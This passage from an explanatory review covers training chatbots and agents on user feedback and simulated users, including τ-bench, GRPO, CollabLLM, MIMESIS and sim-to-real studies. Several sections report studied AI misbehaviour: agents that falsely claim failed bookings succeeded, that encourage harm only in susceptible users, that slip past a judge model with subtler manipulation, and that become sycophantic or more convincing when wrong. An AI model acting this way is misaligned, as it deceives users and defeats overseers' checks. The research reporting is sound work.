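The researchers then recruited 200 people online for ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a version of Llama-3-8B trained with immediate feedback, and ten used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants could ask about the feature or the price before deciding whether to buy. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. All participants gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The regret rate in the table is based on these returns and is unrelated to the regret formula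 for modelling raters' choices.

| Measure | Trained with immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings are practically the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. The differences in the other three rows are statistically significant. For the chatbot trained with hindsight, people who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to get more utility. The researchers found no significant correlation for the other chatbot, which suggests that training had removed much of the information about utility that immediate ratings would otherwise contain.

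### Limits of the shopping experiments

The participants were real people, but a language model gave all the feedback used in training. To compare the model's judgments with people's, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten other scenarios. The model's choice of the better shop matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchase decisions matched people's in 95% of cases. The ten matches are encouraging but weak evidence, since a model that agrees with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about 6% of the time.

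Both chatbot models were small, and the human study used pre-written replies. Participants chose from a few fixed questions and could not ask the chatbot where it had found a specification. They also paid nothing for the products. A real buyer might be more suspicious before buying and angrier afterwards, so the size of the effect may be different in real shops.

A chatbot trained with partial hindsight could still mislead users. In one example, a simulated customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model and had no reason to complain, because it met the requirement. Similarly, a traveller who arrives on time may never learn that the agent overlooked a cheaper flight.

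It is also much easier to simulate whether a television has a certain screen than whether a traveller will reach the next gate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences develop over several stages, and that people value the same outcome differently. The customers in their experiments had one fixed requirement, so the method has yet to be shown to work when the simulator doesn't know what the person wants.

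### An agent that singled out susceptible users

Immediate feedback can also teach an agent to treat users differently according to how they rate it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with simulated users in therapy-like conversations, bookings, advice on risky decisions and political questions. In each round, the users rated the current version of Llama-3-8B thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers trained the next version on those ratings.

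In the booking setting, the user wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the agent mentioned the error. Over several rounds, the agent learned to hide the failure, often by saying that the booking had succeeded. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds in these experiments even though the model had already received safety training. The researchers saw similar changes in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

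In the therapy-like setting, the team varied the share of users who would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% would, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour in them, while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

Such a small minority can matter because the agent can tell users apart. Suppose a harmful reply raises the rating by 1 with a susceptible user and lowers it by 1 with anyone else. Giving the harmful reply to everyone changes the average rating by 0.02 − 0.98, or −0.96, so training discourages it. Giving it only to the susceptible 2% raises the average by 0.02 and leaves other users' ratings unchanged. A reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

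Public tests of toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests) often failed to detect the change. Adding ordinary safety data improved the test scores but did little to stop the behaviour in the therapy-like setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using a judge model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting it led the model to replace false claims of success with subtler attempts to discourage the user from booking, which were harder for the judge to detect.

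The experiments used only simulated users, whom the researchers instructed to reward bad behaviour. The researchers describe their setup for advice on risky decisions as unrealistic. The experiments therefore don't estimate how many real users would give such feedback, but they suggest that a good average rating does little to protect the few who would.

Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only exploit weaknesses that annotators have in common. Users often give it a lot of information about themselves, so it can also exploit weaknesses particular to one user.

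### Do annotators become easier to mislead?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. In one task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long text and argued for it. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and ten programming students, who had ten minutes per program. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and earned more for correct judgements.

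| Task and source of the training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted as correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions; preference model fitted to judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions; preference model fitted to general chatbot comparisons | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs; passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

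Evaluators approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often after RLHF, but the work was barely more correct. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had guessed between the two answers. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain this, since the programming students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

There is a serious objection to calling this the result of ordinary RLHF. In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, researchers who had wanted to build on the study examined its code. The training software cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the preference model never received the text at all. The model could therefore learn to sound convincing but could hardly learn to be correct. The researchers fixed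 these problems for the setup in the second row, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared.

The critics did not rerun the other two setups or repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design, although their paper doesn't mention it. The evaluators' errors are still good evidence that a model can learn to make wrong answers more convincing to people trying to catch them, but the study is poor evidence that this usually happens when the model and the preference model have the information they need. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that user feedback has already caused this problem in systems in real use.

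### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

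The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but says they can favour agreeable replies. It believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Giving user ratings more weight in the reward can favor agreeable replies over candid ones, even if the primary signal doesn't change. Suppose an agreeable reply scores 0.3 lower than a candid one on the primary signal but 0.5 higher on user ratings. Its total reward is 0.14 lower than the candid reply's if ratings make up 20% of the total, but 0.10 higher if they make up 50%.

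OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes may have combined to cause the problem. The ratings therefore probably contributed, but nobody has published evidence that they would have caused the problem alone.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage. If users approve too readily of agreeable replies, those measures contain the same error as the training reward, and a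 bigger A/B test would have made them more precise without correcting that error. Cursor, by contrast, discovered its agent's excessive questions by monitoring the rate of edits, which was not part of the reward.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

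### Does sycophancy persist in 2026?

The answer depends partly on which form of sycophancy is tested. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes one benchmark, SYCON Bench, that measures how quickly a model changes its position under repeated pressure from the user, and another, ELEPHANT, that measures excessive validation of how users want to see themselves. A model that has improved on one may still do badly on the other.

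*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date. Every model gave more considerations for the participant's view than against it, and on average agreed with participants and flattered them. The first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones. Since 2024, sycophancy has risen only slightly, and the trend is not statistically significant (p = 0.136). So the attention that followed the GPT-4o episode has not visibly reduced sycophancy on this measure.

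The same experiments also included chatbots built to be more sycophantic than any of the models compared, and even these did not polarise participants' choices. This makes the link between sycophancy and harm less clear. Sycophancy may cause other kinds of harm, or it may mainly harm a minority of people, which an average would not show.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more serious effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They classified conversations that could lead users to believe false things, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

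In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users had sent personal messages written by the assistant and later regretted it because the messages did not sound like them. Moderate and severe risks also appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why, though changes in who gives feedback may explain part of the increase. They usually measured the potential for harm, since they could seldom tell from the logs what users did next. Users could also have given high ratings because they really wanted somebody else to make the decisions.

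### Changing what the agent gets rewarded for

Delayed ratings are the most direct remedy because some effects take weeks to appear. In a month-long experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that an AI system that sought a relationship with the user improved people's mood by 2.5 percentage points more than one that avoided it. The benefit faded over repeated sessions, and people's psychosocial health did not improve. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect described in its title. It assigned 1,400 people to sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI advice, or to no advice, and those who received advice had 12 conversations over three weeks. A rating at the end of the first conversation could not have captured either effect.

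But a delay helps only if the user learns something in the meantime. The customer with the $950 dishwasher would probably still be satisfied a month later. People may also fail to connect a later problem with the advice. A traveller who misses a flight may blame the airline, even though the agent said that 35 minutes was plenty.

Outcome records depend less than ratings do on what the user notices. Suppose the agent must state the chance of making a connecting flight, and the developer later scores the statement by its squared error, counting a made connection as 1 and a missed one as 0. If the true chance is 60%, claiming 95% gives an average error of about 0.36, while claiming 60% gives 0.24, the lowest possible. The exaggeration that raised the traveller's rating therefore worsens the agent's score. But somebody has to record the outcome, and an airline that knows whether a passenger boarded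 the second flight doesn't know whether the passenger missed a wedding.

Simulated consequences are available immediately and put nobody at risk. In the flight example, hindsight simulation would favor the slower flight as long as the world model estimated the chance of making the connection at below 90%. If the world model also estimated that chance at 95%, the agent would have no reason to exaggerate but would still learn to book the wrong flight. The evaluator in RLHS considers both the conversation and the simulated outcome, so a charming agent may still have some advantage.

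A developer can also leave user ratings out of the reward and still use them to direct reviewers to conversations worth reading. Training on negative ratings alone can teach an agent to hide bad news. These ratings usually indicate a real problem, but the simulated users of Williams and colleagues also gave negative feedback to an agent that honestly reported a failed booking. Replacing users' ratings with an ordinary preference model doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes preferred the reply with the greater potential for harm.

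On Monday, the traveller already knows whether the agent understood the request and whether its question about connections was annoying. Their rating is probably the best evidence of both. But they can only predict whether 35 minutes is enough, so for that a developer should rely on arrival records, or on simulated trips where there are no records.

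## How does a simulated user produce a training signal?

Simulated users are attractive mainly because they can produce conversations in large numbers. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent for 100 steps, with 64 tasks per step and eight conversations per task, for a total of 51,200 conversations. In *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), people talked with a writing assistant for an average of 28 minutes per conversation and earned $10 for each one. At those rates, 51,200 conversations would take people about 24,000 hours and cost about half a million dollars.

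A developer can also give two versions of an agent the same request and the same fares, or write a rare case, such as an airline cancelling the second flight while the traveller is still deciding. *T1-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that handle service requests, keeps its data and tools fixed so that other people can reproduce its results. An untrained agent's booking mistakes in simulation also don't affect real travellers.

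According to *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), researchers in the 2000s simulated users with rule-based programs. Each program had a goal and an agenda of pending actions, which determined what the simulated user did next. Neural networks later replaced some of the rules, and most researchers now instruct a general language model to play the user.

### The parts of a simulator

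*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used example built at the company Sierra, simulates customers of an online shop and an airline. The table shows one of its retail tasks beside an invented version for the flight.

| Part | τ-bench retail task | Flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal | Return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and a chair for the cheapest versions; if only one is possible, do whichever saves more | Move the flight to Friday; pay up to 60 euros extra to avoid a connection of under an hour, because of a wedding on Saturday |
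| Persona | In debt, sad and very brief | Types on a phone and answers only what the agent asks |
| Writer of the user's messages | GPT-4, given the goal, the persona and the conversation | A language model given the same kinds of information |
| Tools and database | 15 tools; 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders | Tools for searching and booking; a list of Friday flights |
| Stopping rule | The user model produces a stop marker | The same, or a limit of eight messages |
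| Scorer | A program that checks the final database and the agent's messages | A judge model that reads the goal and the whole conversation |

The agent sees the conversation, the results of its own commands and a document with the company's rules. It never sees the goal card, which contains the simulated user's hidden goal and persona. If it could read the card, it would have no reason to ask about the connection. The scorer needs the card to determine that 35 minutes was too short for this traveller.

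In τ-bench, the reward is the product of two checks:

reward = (final database is correct) × (messages contain the required information)

Each check gives 1 or 0. In the retail task, the agent has to return the water bottle, change nothing else in the database, and tell the customer two amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. The wording of its messages doesn't affect the result. In one airline task, the customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the rules forbid, so the agent has to refuse and suggest cancelling and rebooking instead.

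This scoring only works if each task has exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote an instruction, ran an agent on it, looked for ambiguities and revised it. If an instruction left out the payment method, the user model might pick a different one each time, and the final database would vary. They ran more than 40 trials of each retail task and checked every task with a success rate of zero or close to it. Because the instruction specifies in advance everything the customer wants, the agent can learn to find out what that is, but it gets no practice with undecided customers.

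The agent can also get a reward of 1 despite making a mistake. It might return the bottle without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's rules but leaves the database in the same state as if the agent had asked.

Because the user model words its messages differently each time, repeating a task shows how reliable an agent is. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single try but only about 25% eight times in a row. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved about 2% eight times in a row (0.61⁸). The agent therefore solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

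Some simulated users can act as well as talk. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), both the agent and the user can use tools in the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. This resembles a support worker and a customer troubleshooting together.

A simulated user can serve as a conversation partner, a rater or both. In τ-bench, it is only a partner, and a program does the scoring. In the shopping experiments of Liang and colleagues, the simulated customer also chose the shop with the better service, and that choice supplied the reward. The two roles go wrong in different ways. An unrealistic partner gives the agent practice in conversations that people would not have, while a poor rater rewards the wrong result even when the conversation is realistic. An agent can also learn to flatter a rater it has been talking to, a problem that scoring against a database avoids.

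### The user as part of the environment

In reinforcement learning, the environment's dynamics determine what happens after each action:

next state ~ P(next state | current state, action)

In τ-bench, the state includes the database and the conversation. The same command on the same data always has the same result, but the conversation is unpredictable because the user model samples its next message at random. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the user as the environment's transition function, the rule that produces the next state.

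Suppose the agent asks whether a 35-minute connection is acceptable. The traveller may reply "no", "how much would I save?" or "just book it", and each reply calls for a different next action. A simulated user reacts to the agent, unlike the recorded people in DeepMind's simulated house, but the agent only gets practice with the reactions that the simulator tends to produce. If the simulated traveller always answers politely and in full, the agent will get no practice with curt replies such as "just book it".

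### One training step on the flight request

Suppose the agent makes four attempts with the goal card in the table. In the first, it reports that the cheapest Friday flight has a 35-minute connection and that a flight with a 70-minute connection costs 40 euros more. It asks which flight the traveller wants and whether they would like a window seat. The user model chooses the longer connection and replies that either seat is fine. The agent books the flight, and the user model ends the conversation. The judge, which is given the card, scores this attempt 8 out of 10, deducting points for the unnecessary seat question.

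Many developers turn such scores into a training signal with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which both Suh and colleagues and Phan and colleagues used. It compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

| Attempt | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about the connection and the seat, then books the 70-minute connection | 8 | +1.41 |
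| Books a direct flight for 150 euros more without asking | 5 | 0 |
| Asks six questions, then books the 70-minute connection | 5 | 0 |
| Books the 35-minute connection immediately | 2 | −1.41 |

The average is 5. The scores differ from it by 3, 0, 0 and −3, so the standard deviation is √(18/4), or 2.12. Dividing each difference by 2.12 gives 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes the agent's messages and commands in the first attempt more likely and those in the last less likely. The traveller's messages and the tool results affect what the agent does next, but they don't count in the loss because the agent didn't write them.

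A limit keeps each update small. Phan and colleagues used a 20% limit, so if a word had a probability of 0.10 when the agent wrote it, raising that probability above 0.12 brings no extra benefit.

Subtracting the average avoids penalising the agent when a card is difficult, but it also means the agent learns nothing from four equally good or equally bad attempts. Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify trivial differences. If the judge had given scores of 5.1, 5.0, 5.0 and 4.9, the advantages would again be +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, even if the differences were noise in the judge's scoring.

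In this simple version, every word of an attempt gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces the needless seat question in the best attempt. The two middle attempts get no correction, although one overspent and the other asked too many questions.

### Looking ahead from a single reply

Wu and colleagues deal with this by scoring individual replies according to what follows them. Ordinary RLHF judges a reply as soon as the model has written it, when a clarifying question has not yet achieved anything. Their method, CollabLLM, simulates several ways in which the conversation could continue and averages the scores:

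reward of a reply = average score of the conversations simulated after it

A conversation's score combines success at the task, a penalty for the amount of text the user must read and write, and a judge model's rating of how engaging the assistant was. The simulation usually covers only the next few turns to limit computation.

In the flight example, suppose that booking the 35-minute connection immediately scores 0.5 and that asking about it scores 0, since the traveller still has no booking. The developer then simulates three continuations of each. After the immediate booking, the simulated traveller objects in two of the three continuations, and the conversations score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, an average of 0.37. After the question, they score 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, an average of 0.77. The question now has the higher reward, although no real traveller has answered it. This result depends on how often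 the simulated traveller objects, which the user model determines.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. The tasks were editing documents, writing code and solving mathematics problems. They compared it with the same model when it was only instructed to ask questions:

| Measure | Instructed to ask | Trained with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
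| Similarity to the target document (BLEU score) | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passed the tests | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Engagement in document editing, rated by a judge model | 62 | 92 |

The paper's headline improvement of 18.5% is the average relative gain in the first three rows, so it partly reflects low starting scores. The much larger gain in engagement is based on a judge model's ratings, and similar ratings were part of the training reward. Rewards that took future turns into account worked better than several kinds of immediate reward, and looking two turns ahead gave the best balance between benefit and computation.

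In another test, 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants. People who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than people who used the original. When the model was only instructed to ask questions, people took longer than with the original. Some people complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given.

Another test helps explain that complaint: training taught the model to ask more often, but only partly taught it when to ask. Wu and colleagues gave a model trained on the coding task a set of questions, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%.

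A developer who has the goal card can score each question the agent asks. Suppose a correct booking scores 1, each question subtracts 0.05, and asking about the connection raises the chance of a correct booking from 60% to 95%. Asking about the connection then raises the expected score by 0.35 − 0.05, or 0.30, while asking about the seat lowers it by 0.05. The penalty can also depend on the person. If the card describes a traveller who hates being asked things, the developer might set the penalty at 0.40, and then even asking about the connection lowers the expected score. The agent can only adapt to such a traveller if the conversation or a stored profile reveals that preference. Somebody also has to choose the penalty, and neither 0.05 nor 0.40 comes from a real traveller.

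### Role-played and fitted users

A role-played simulator is easy to build, but it tends to behave like the assistant it was trained to be. Naous and colleagues tested this by having the simulated user ask a multiple-choice question, to which the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, stayed in role only 39% of the time and otherwise tried to answer its own question. It also abandoned its goal fairly easily when the assistant suggested something else, and it hardly ever ended a conversation at the right point. If a travel agent practising with this simulator suggested a Saturday flight, the simulated traveller could accept it even if its goal was to fly on another day.

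Naous and colleagues instead trained a language model, UserLM-8b, to write users' messages. Their data came from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that Jin and colleagues also used. GPT-4o first summarised in general terms what each user wanted. UserLM-8b then learned to predict each of the user's messages, and when the user would stop, from the summary and the conversation so far. A developer needs the summary to direct the simulator towards a task, but the summary is kept general because the simulator would just repeat a complete one.

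UserLM-8b predicted users' messages in a separate collection of conversations much better than the other models. Its perplexity was 7.4, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 7.4 equally likely words or word parts at each step. The best model not trained to play users scored 20.8. UserLM-8b also stayed in the user's role 94% of the time. Training gave better results when it started from a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant.

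As the assistant on 65 coding and mathematics tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also simulated the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic. But UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76% of the information in the tasks, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and it often added demands that were not in the tasks, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. The simulator may therefore have caused some of the assistant's failures. In the flight example, a fitted simulator might mention a dog that is not on the goal card, and a scorer that relied on the card could not determine whether the agent had handled the dog correctly.

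Suh and colleagues compared simulators by their effect on training. They trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users, all based on the same model, and kept the judges and training method constant. They tested the assistants on WildBench, which contains 1,024 real WildChat conversations. Each assistant writes the next reply, and judge models check it against a list of requirements for that conversation.

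| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Role-played from the first message | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-played after a real user's first message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-played with varied personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fitted to users' messages | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Using a bigger model improved the fitted simulator but not the role-played one. The trained assistant's win rate rose to 75.0% with a fitted simulator of 32 billion parameters. The fitted simulator's advantage over the simplest role-played one was largest in creative writing, role play and editing, and was not significant in mathematics or coding. This makes sense if realistic simulated users mainly help an assistant find out what somebody wants.

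The comparison somewhat favours the fitted simulator, because WildChat users supplied both its training data and the test conversations. However, in a study with 283 people, participants also preferred the assistant trained with that simulator.

### MIMESIS and the simulator's private reasoning

A log of messages leaves out what the user was thinking. Phan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried to include those thoughts in MIMESIS, a pair of user simulators with 4 and 9 billion parameters. In the first of three training stages, the simulators learned to predict people's next messages from 21.2 million examples. In the second, they trained on ThoughtTrace, 2,155 conversations in which people reported why they had sent each message and what they thought of the assistant's replies. The simulators learned to write a private thought before each message and send the agent only the message.

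With the first stage alone, training on messages without thoughts cut the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one test from 60.7% to 25.7%, and the median length of its reasoning from 540 words to 56. A version trained with people's reported thoughts scored 63.0%, and its reasoning stayed about as long as the original model's.

The third stage was reinforcement learning on 24 tasks. One of them taught the simulator 13 kinds of difficult behaviour that GPT-5.6 had identified in the ThoughtTrace conversations. By far the most common was judging an answer by a standard the user had never mentioned. Others included adding requirements late and refusing to answer clarifying questions. The simulator earned a reward for showing an assigned behaviour in a customer-support case:

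reward = (2.0 × behaviour + 1.5 × timing + 1.0 × naturalness + 0.5 × consistency) / 5

If each part runs from 0 to 1, a simulator that scores perfectly on the first three but contradicts the facts of the case still gets 0.9. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a high reward doesn't guarantee consistency. They assigned no difficult behaviour in a third of the cases so that the simulator would not always be difficult.

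On RealUserSim, which compares simulated conversations with real ones, the 9-billion-parameter version scored 94.0, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5, the best of the other models. On SOUL-Index, a broader benchmark, it led by much less, 65.7 to 64.9. But on a combined measure of behaviour and task success in τ-bench, an earlier fitted simulator, Osim-8B, scored slightly higher than it, 80.4 to 80.2.

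For training agents, the most relevant measure of a simulator may be how difficult it makes a task. An agent running on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with real people, but in 82% to 84% when a leading commercial model played the user. When the 9-billion-parameter version of MIMESIS played the user, success rates differed from those with real people by an average of 6.9 percentage points across levels of task difficulty. With GPT-5.5 as the user, the average difference was 18.8 points.

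The simulator can also exaggerate a trait in its instructions. In one retail case, the instruction described a customer who was reluctant to share information. The person who played this customer asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave them. GPT-5.5 gave them without asking. The larger MIMESIS model kept refusing and eventually asked for a transfer to somebody else.

### Turning private thoughts into feedback on words

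Phan and colleagues then used the 9-billion simulator, without training it further, to train an agent based on Qwen3-8B. They combined GRPO with a second signal. After a conversation, a coaching model reads the agent's reply, the simulator's private thought about it and the simulator's next message, and writes a short note on how to improve. A copy of the agent's model then calculates how likely each word of the original reply would have been if the agent had seen the note:

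weight = σ(5 × log(probability with the note / probability without it))

As in the DPO loss, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training makes each word of the reply more likely in proportion to its weight.

Suppose that in the best flight attempt, the traveller privately thought "why is it asking about seats?", and the coach's note was to ask only about the connection. A word in the connection question gets a weight of 0.97 if the note doubles its probability, a word in the seat question gets 0.03 if the note halves its probability, and any word the note doesn't affect gets 0.5. The extra signal therefore mostly favours the useful question. Unlike the similar signal of Kleine Buening and colleagues, the weight is never negative, so the note can't directly penalise the seat question. The total loss multiplies this signal by only 0.01.

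The notes and private thoughts are used only during training, and the finished agent never receives them. The simulator writes the thoughts, so they may differ from what a real traveller would think.

The researchers trained the agent on five sets of tasks and tested it on those and three others. In the tests, nine language models not used in training played the users. The table's first row gives the paper's overall score. The other two rows give averages over the nine simulated users, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

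| Score | Trained with GPT-5.5 as the user | Trained with MIMESIS | Trained with MIMESIS and coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 26.1 | 29.5 | 31.1 |
| Travel tasks | 13.3 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| τ-bench tasks | 14.1 | 15.6 | 14.3 |

The overall score improved at each step with all nine users. On the travel tasks, nearly all the gain came from coaching. On the τ-bench tasks, coaching cancelled most of the small gain from the better simulator, so the full method did about as well as training with GPT-5.5.

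Some of these scores also depend on whether the simulated user cooperates with the test. In one set of tasks, the agent has to change the user's opinion. Claude Opus 5 refused to play that user in all 672 turns that the researchers examined. Every agent scored zero, but these scores don't measure how well the agents could persuade. A higher score would not necessarily mean that the user benefited, since the reward measures only how far the user's stated opinion moved.

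People contributed the conversations, the reported thoughts and the recordings used for comparison, but no one used the trained agents. Phan and colleagues state that transfer to human users is untested and that simulators from different companies may share the same biases. The agreement among nine simulated users is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

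## Do agents trained or tested on simulated users work with real people?

A simulated traveller may give the booking reference before the agent asks for it, or accept the wrong flight without complaint. An agent that does well with such users may do worse with people. Researchers call the difference between simulated and real users the sim-to-real gap, a term from robotics. The gap makes an agent look better or worse in tests than it is, and training on simulated users can prepare the agent for behaviour that real users don't show.

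### 451 people in the customer's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real people on the τ-bench customer-service tests in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people online in the United States to play the customers described in the benchmark's instructions and talk to an agent running on GPT-5.2. Three different groups each covered all 165 airline and retail tasks. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

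With people, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations according to the benchmark's automatic reward. With most of the general-purpose models it succeeded more often, and the highest rate was 77.8%. The models' messages also differed from people's:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite words such as "please" or "thanks" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
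| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changes of approach, such as "let's try…" | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the participant typed only those, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, thanked the agent and finished in three turns. In an airline task, the agent looked up the wrong reservation. The participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised and asked for help finding the right one, but also told the agent to add three bags to a different reservation.

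To compare the simulators, Zhou and colleagues built an index from 0 to 100 that averages six scores. Four of them cover the customer's style, disclosure of information, clarification and reactions to errors. Each of these averages several behaviours, and the formula for a behaviour is:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

M is the simulator's figure and H is the figure for people. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a similarity of 6.7. The similarity for polite messages is 47.6. The fifth score compares the agent's success rate with simulated customers to its success rate with human customers, at five levels of task difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings that simulated and human customers gave the agent.

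The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the groups of participants scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with one another. It came close to people in its reactions to errors (87.6) but not in style (45.1).

The formula gives rare behaviours a lot of weight. In a smaller test on 50 tasks, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of their messages and GPT-5-mini never did, which gives a similarity of 0. With a new prompt that told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and get frustrated, GPT-5-mini asked for clarification in 1.0% of its messages, and the similarity rose to 89. Politeness fell from 44% of messages to 28%, closer to people's 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%. Overall, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The researchers tried only one such prompt, so a better one may exist.

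Four of the 31 models were trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation, and the agent succeeded less often with each of them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions. One of the four was UserLM-8B, which Naous and colleagues trained on ChatGPT users' messages. It gave nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details per message as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. It may therefore have made the tasks harder by playing the customer badly.

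The participants were playing a part too, and lost nothing if the agent failed. The researchers kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that participants had followed their instructions. This probably removed some careless or stubborn customers, so real customers may differ from the simulators even more. The measure of reactions to errors is rough because it counts certain words in all the customer's messages, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

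### When the reward and the customer disagree

After each conversation, the participants said whether the agent had completed the task. They said it had in 70.6% of the attempts that failed the automatic check (a reward of 0). They judged 33% of the attempts that passed (a reward of 1) unsuccessful or only partly successful, so they considered at most 67% of those successful. The participants were therefore at least as likely to consider an attempt successful when it had failed the check as when it had passed.

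If 63.6% of attempts earned the reward, participants considered about 68% successful, so the overall rates are close. But participants' judgments differed from the reward on nearly half of the individual attempts. Training on this reward would discourage many conversations that participants thought had gone well.

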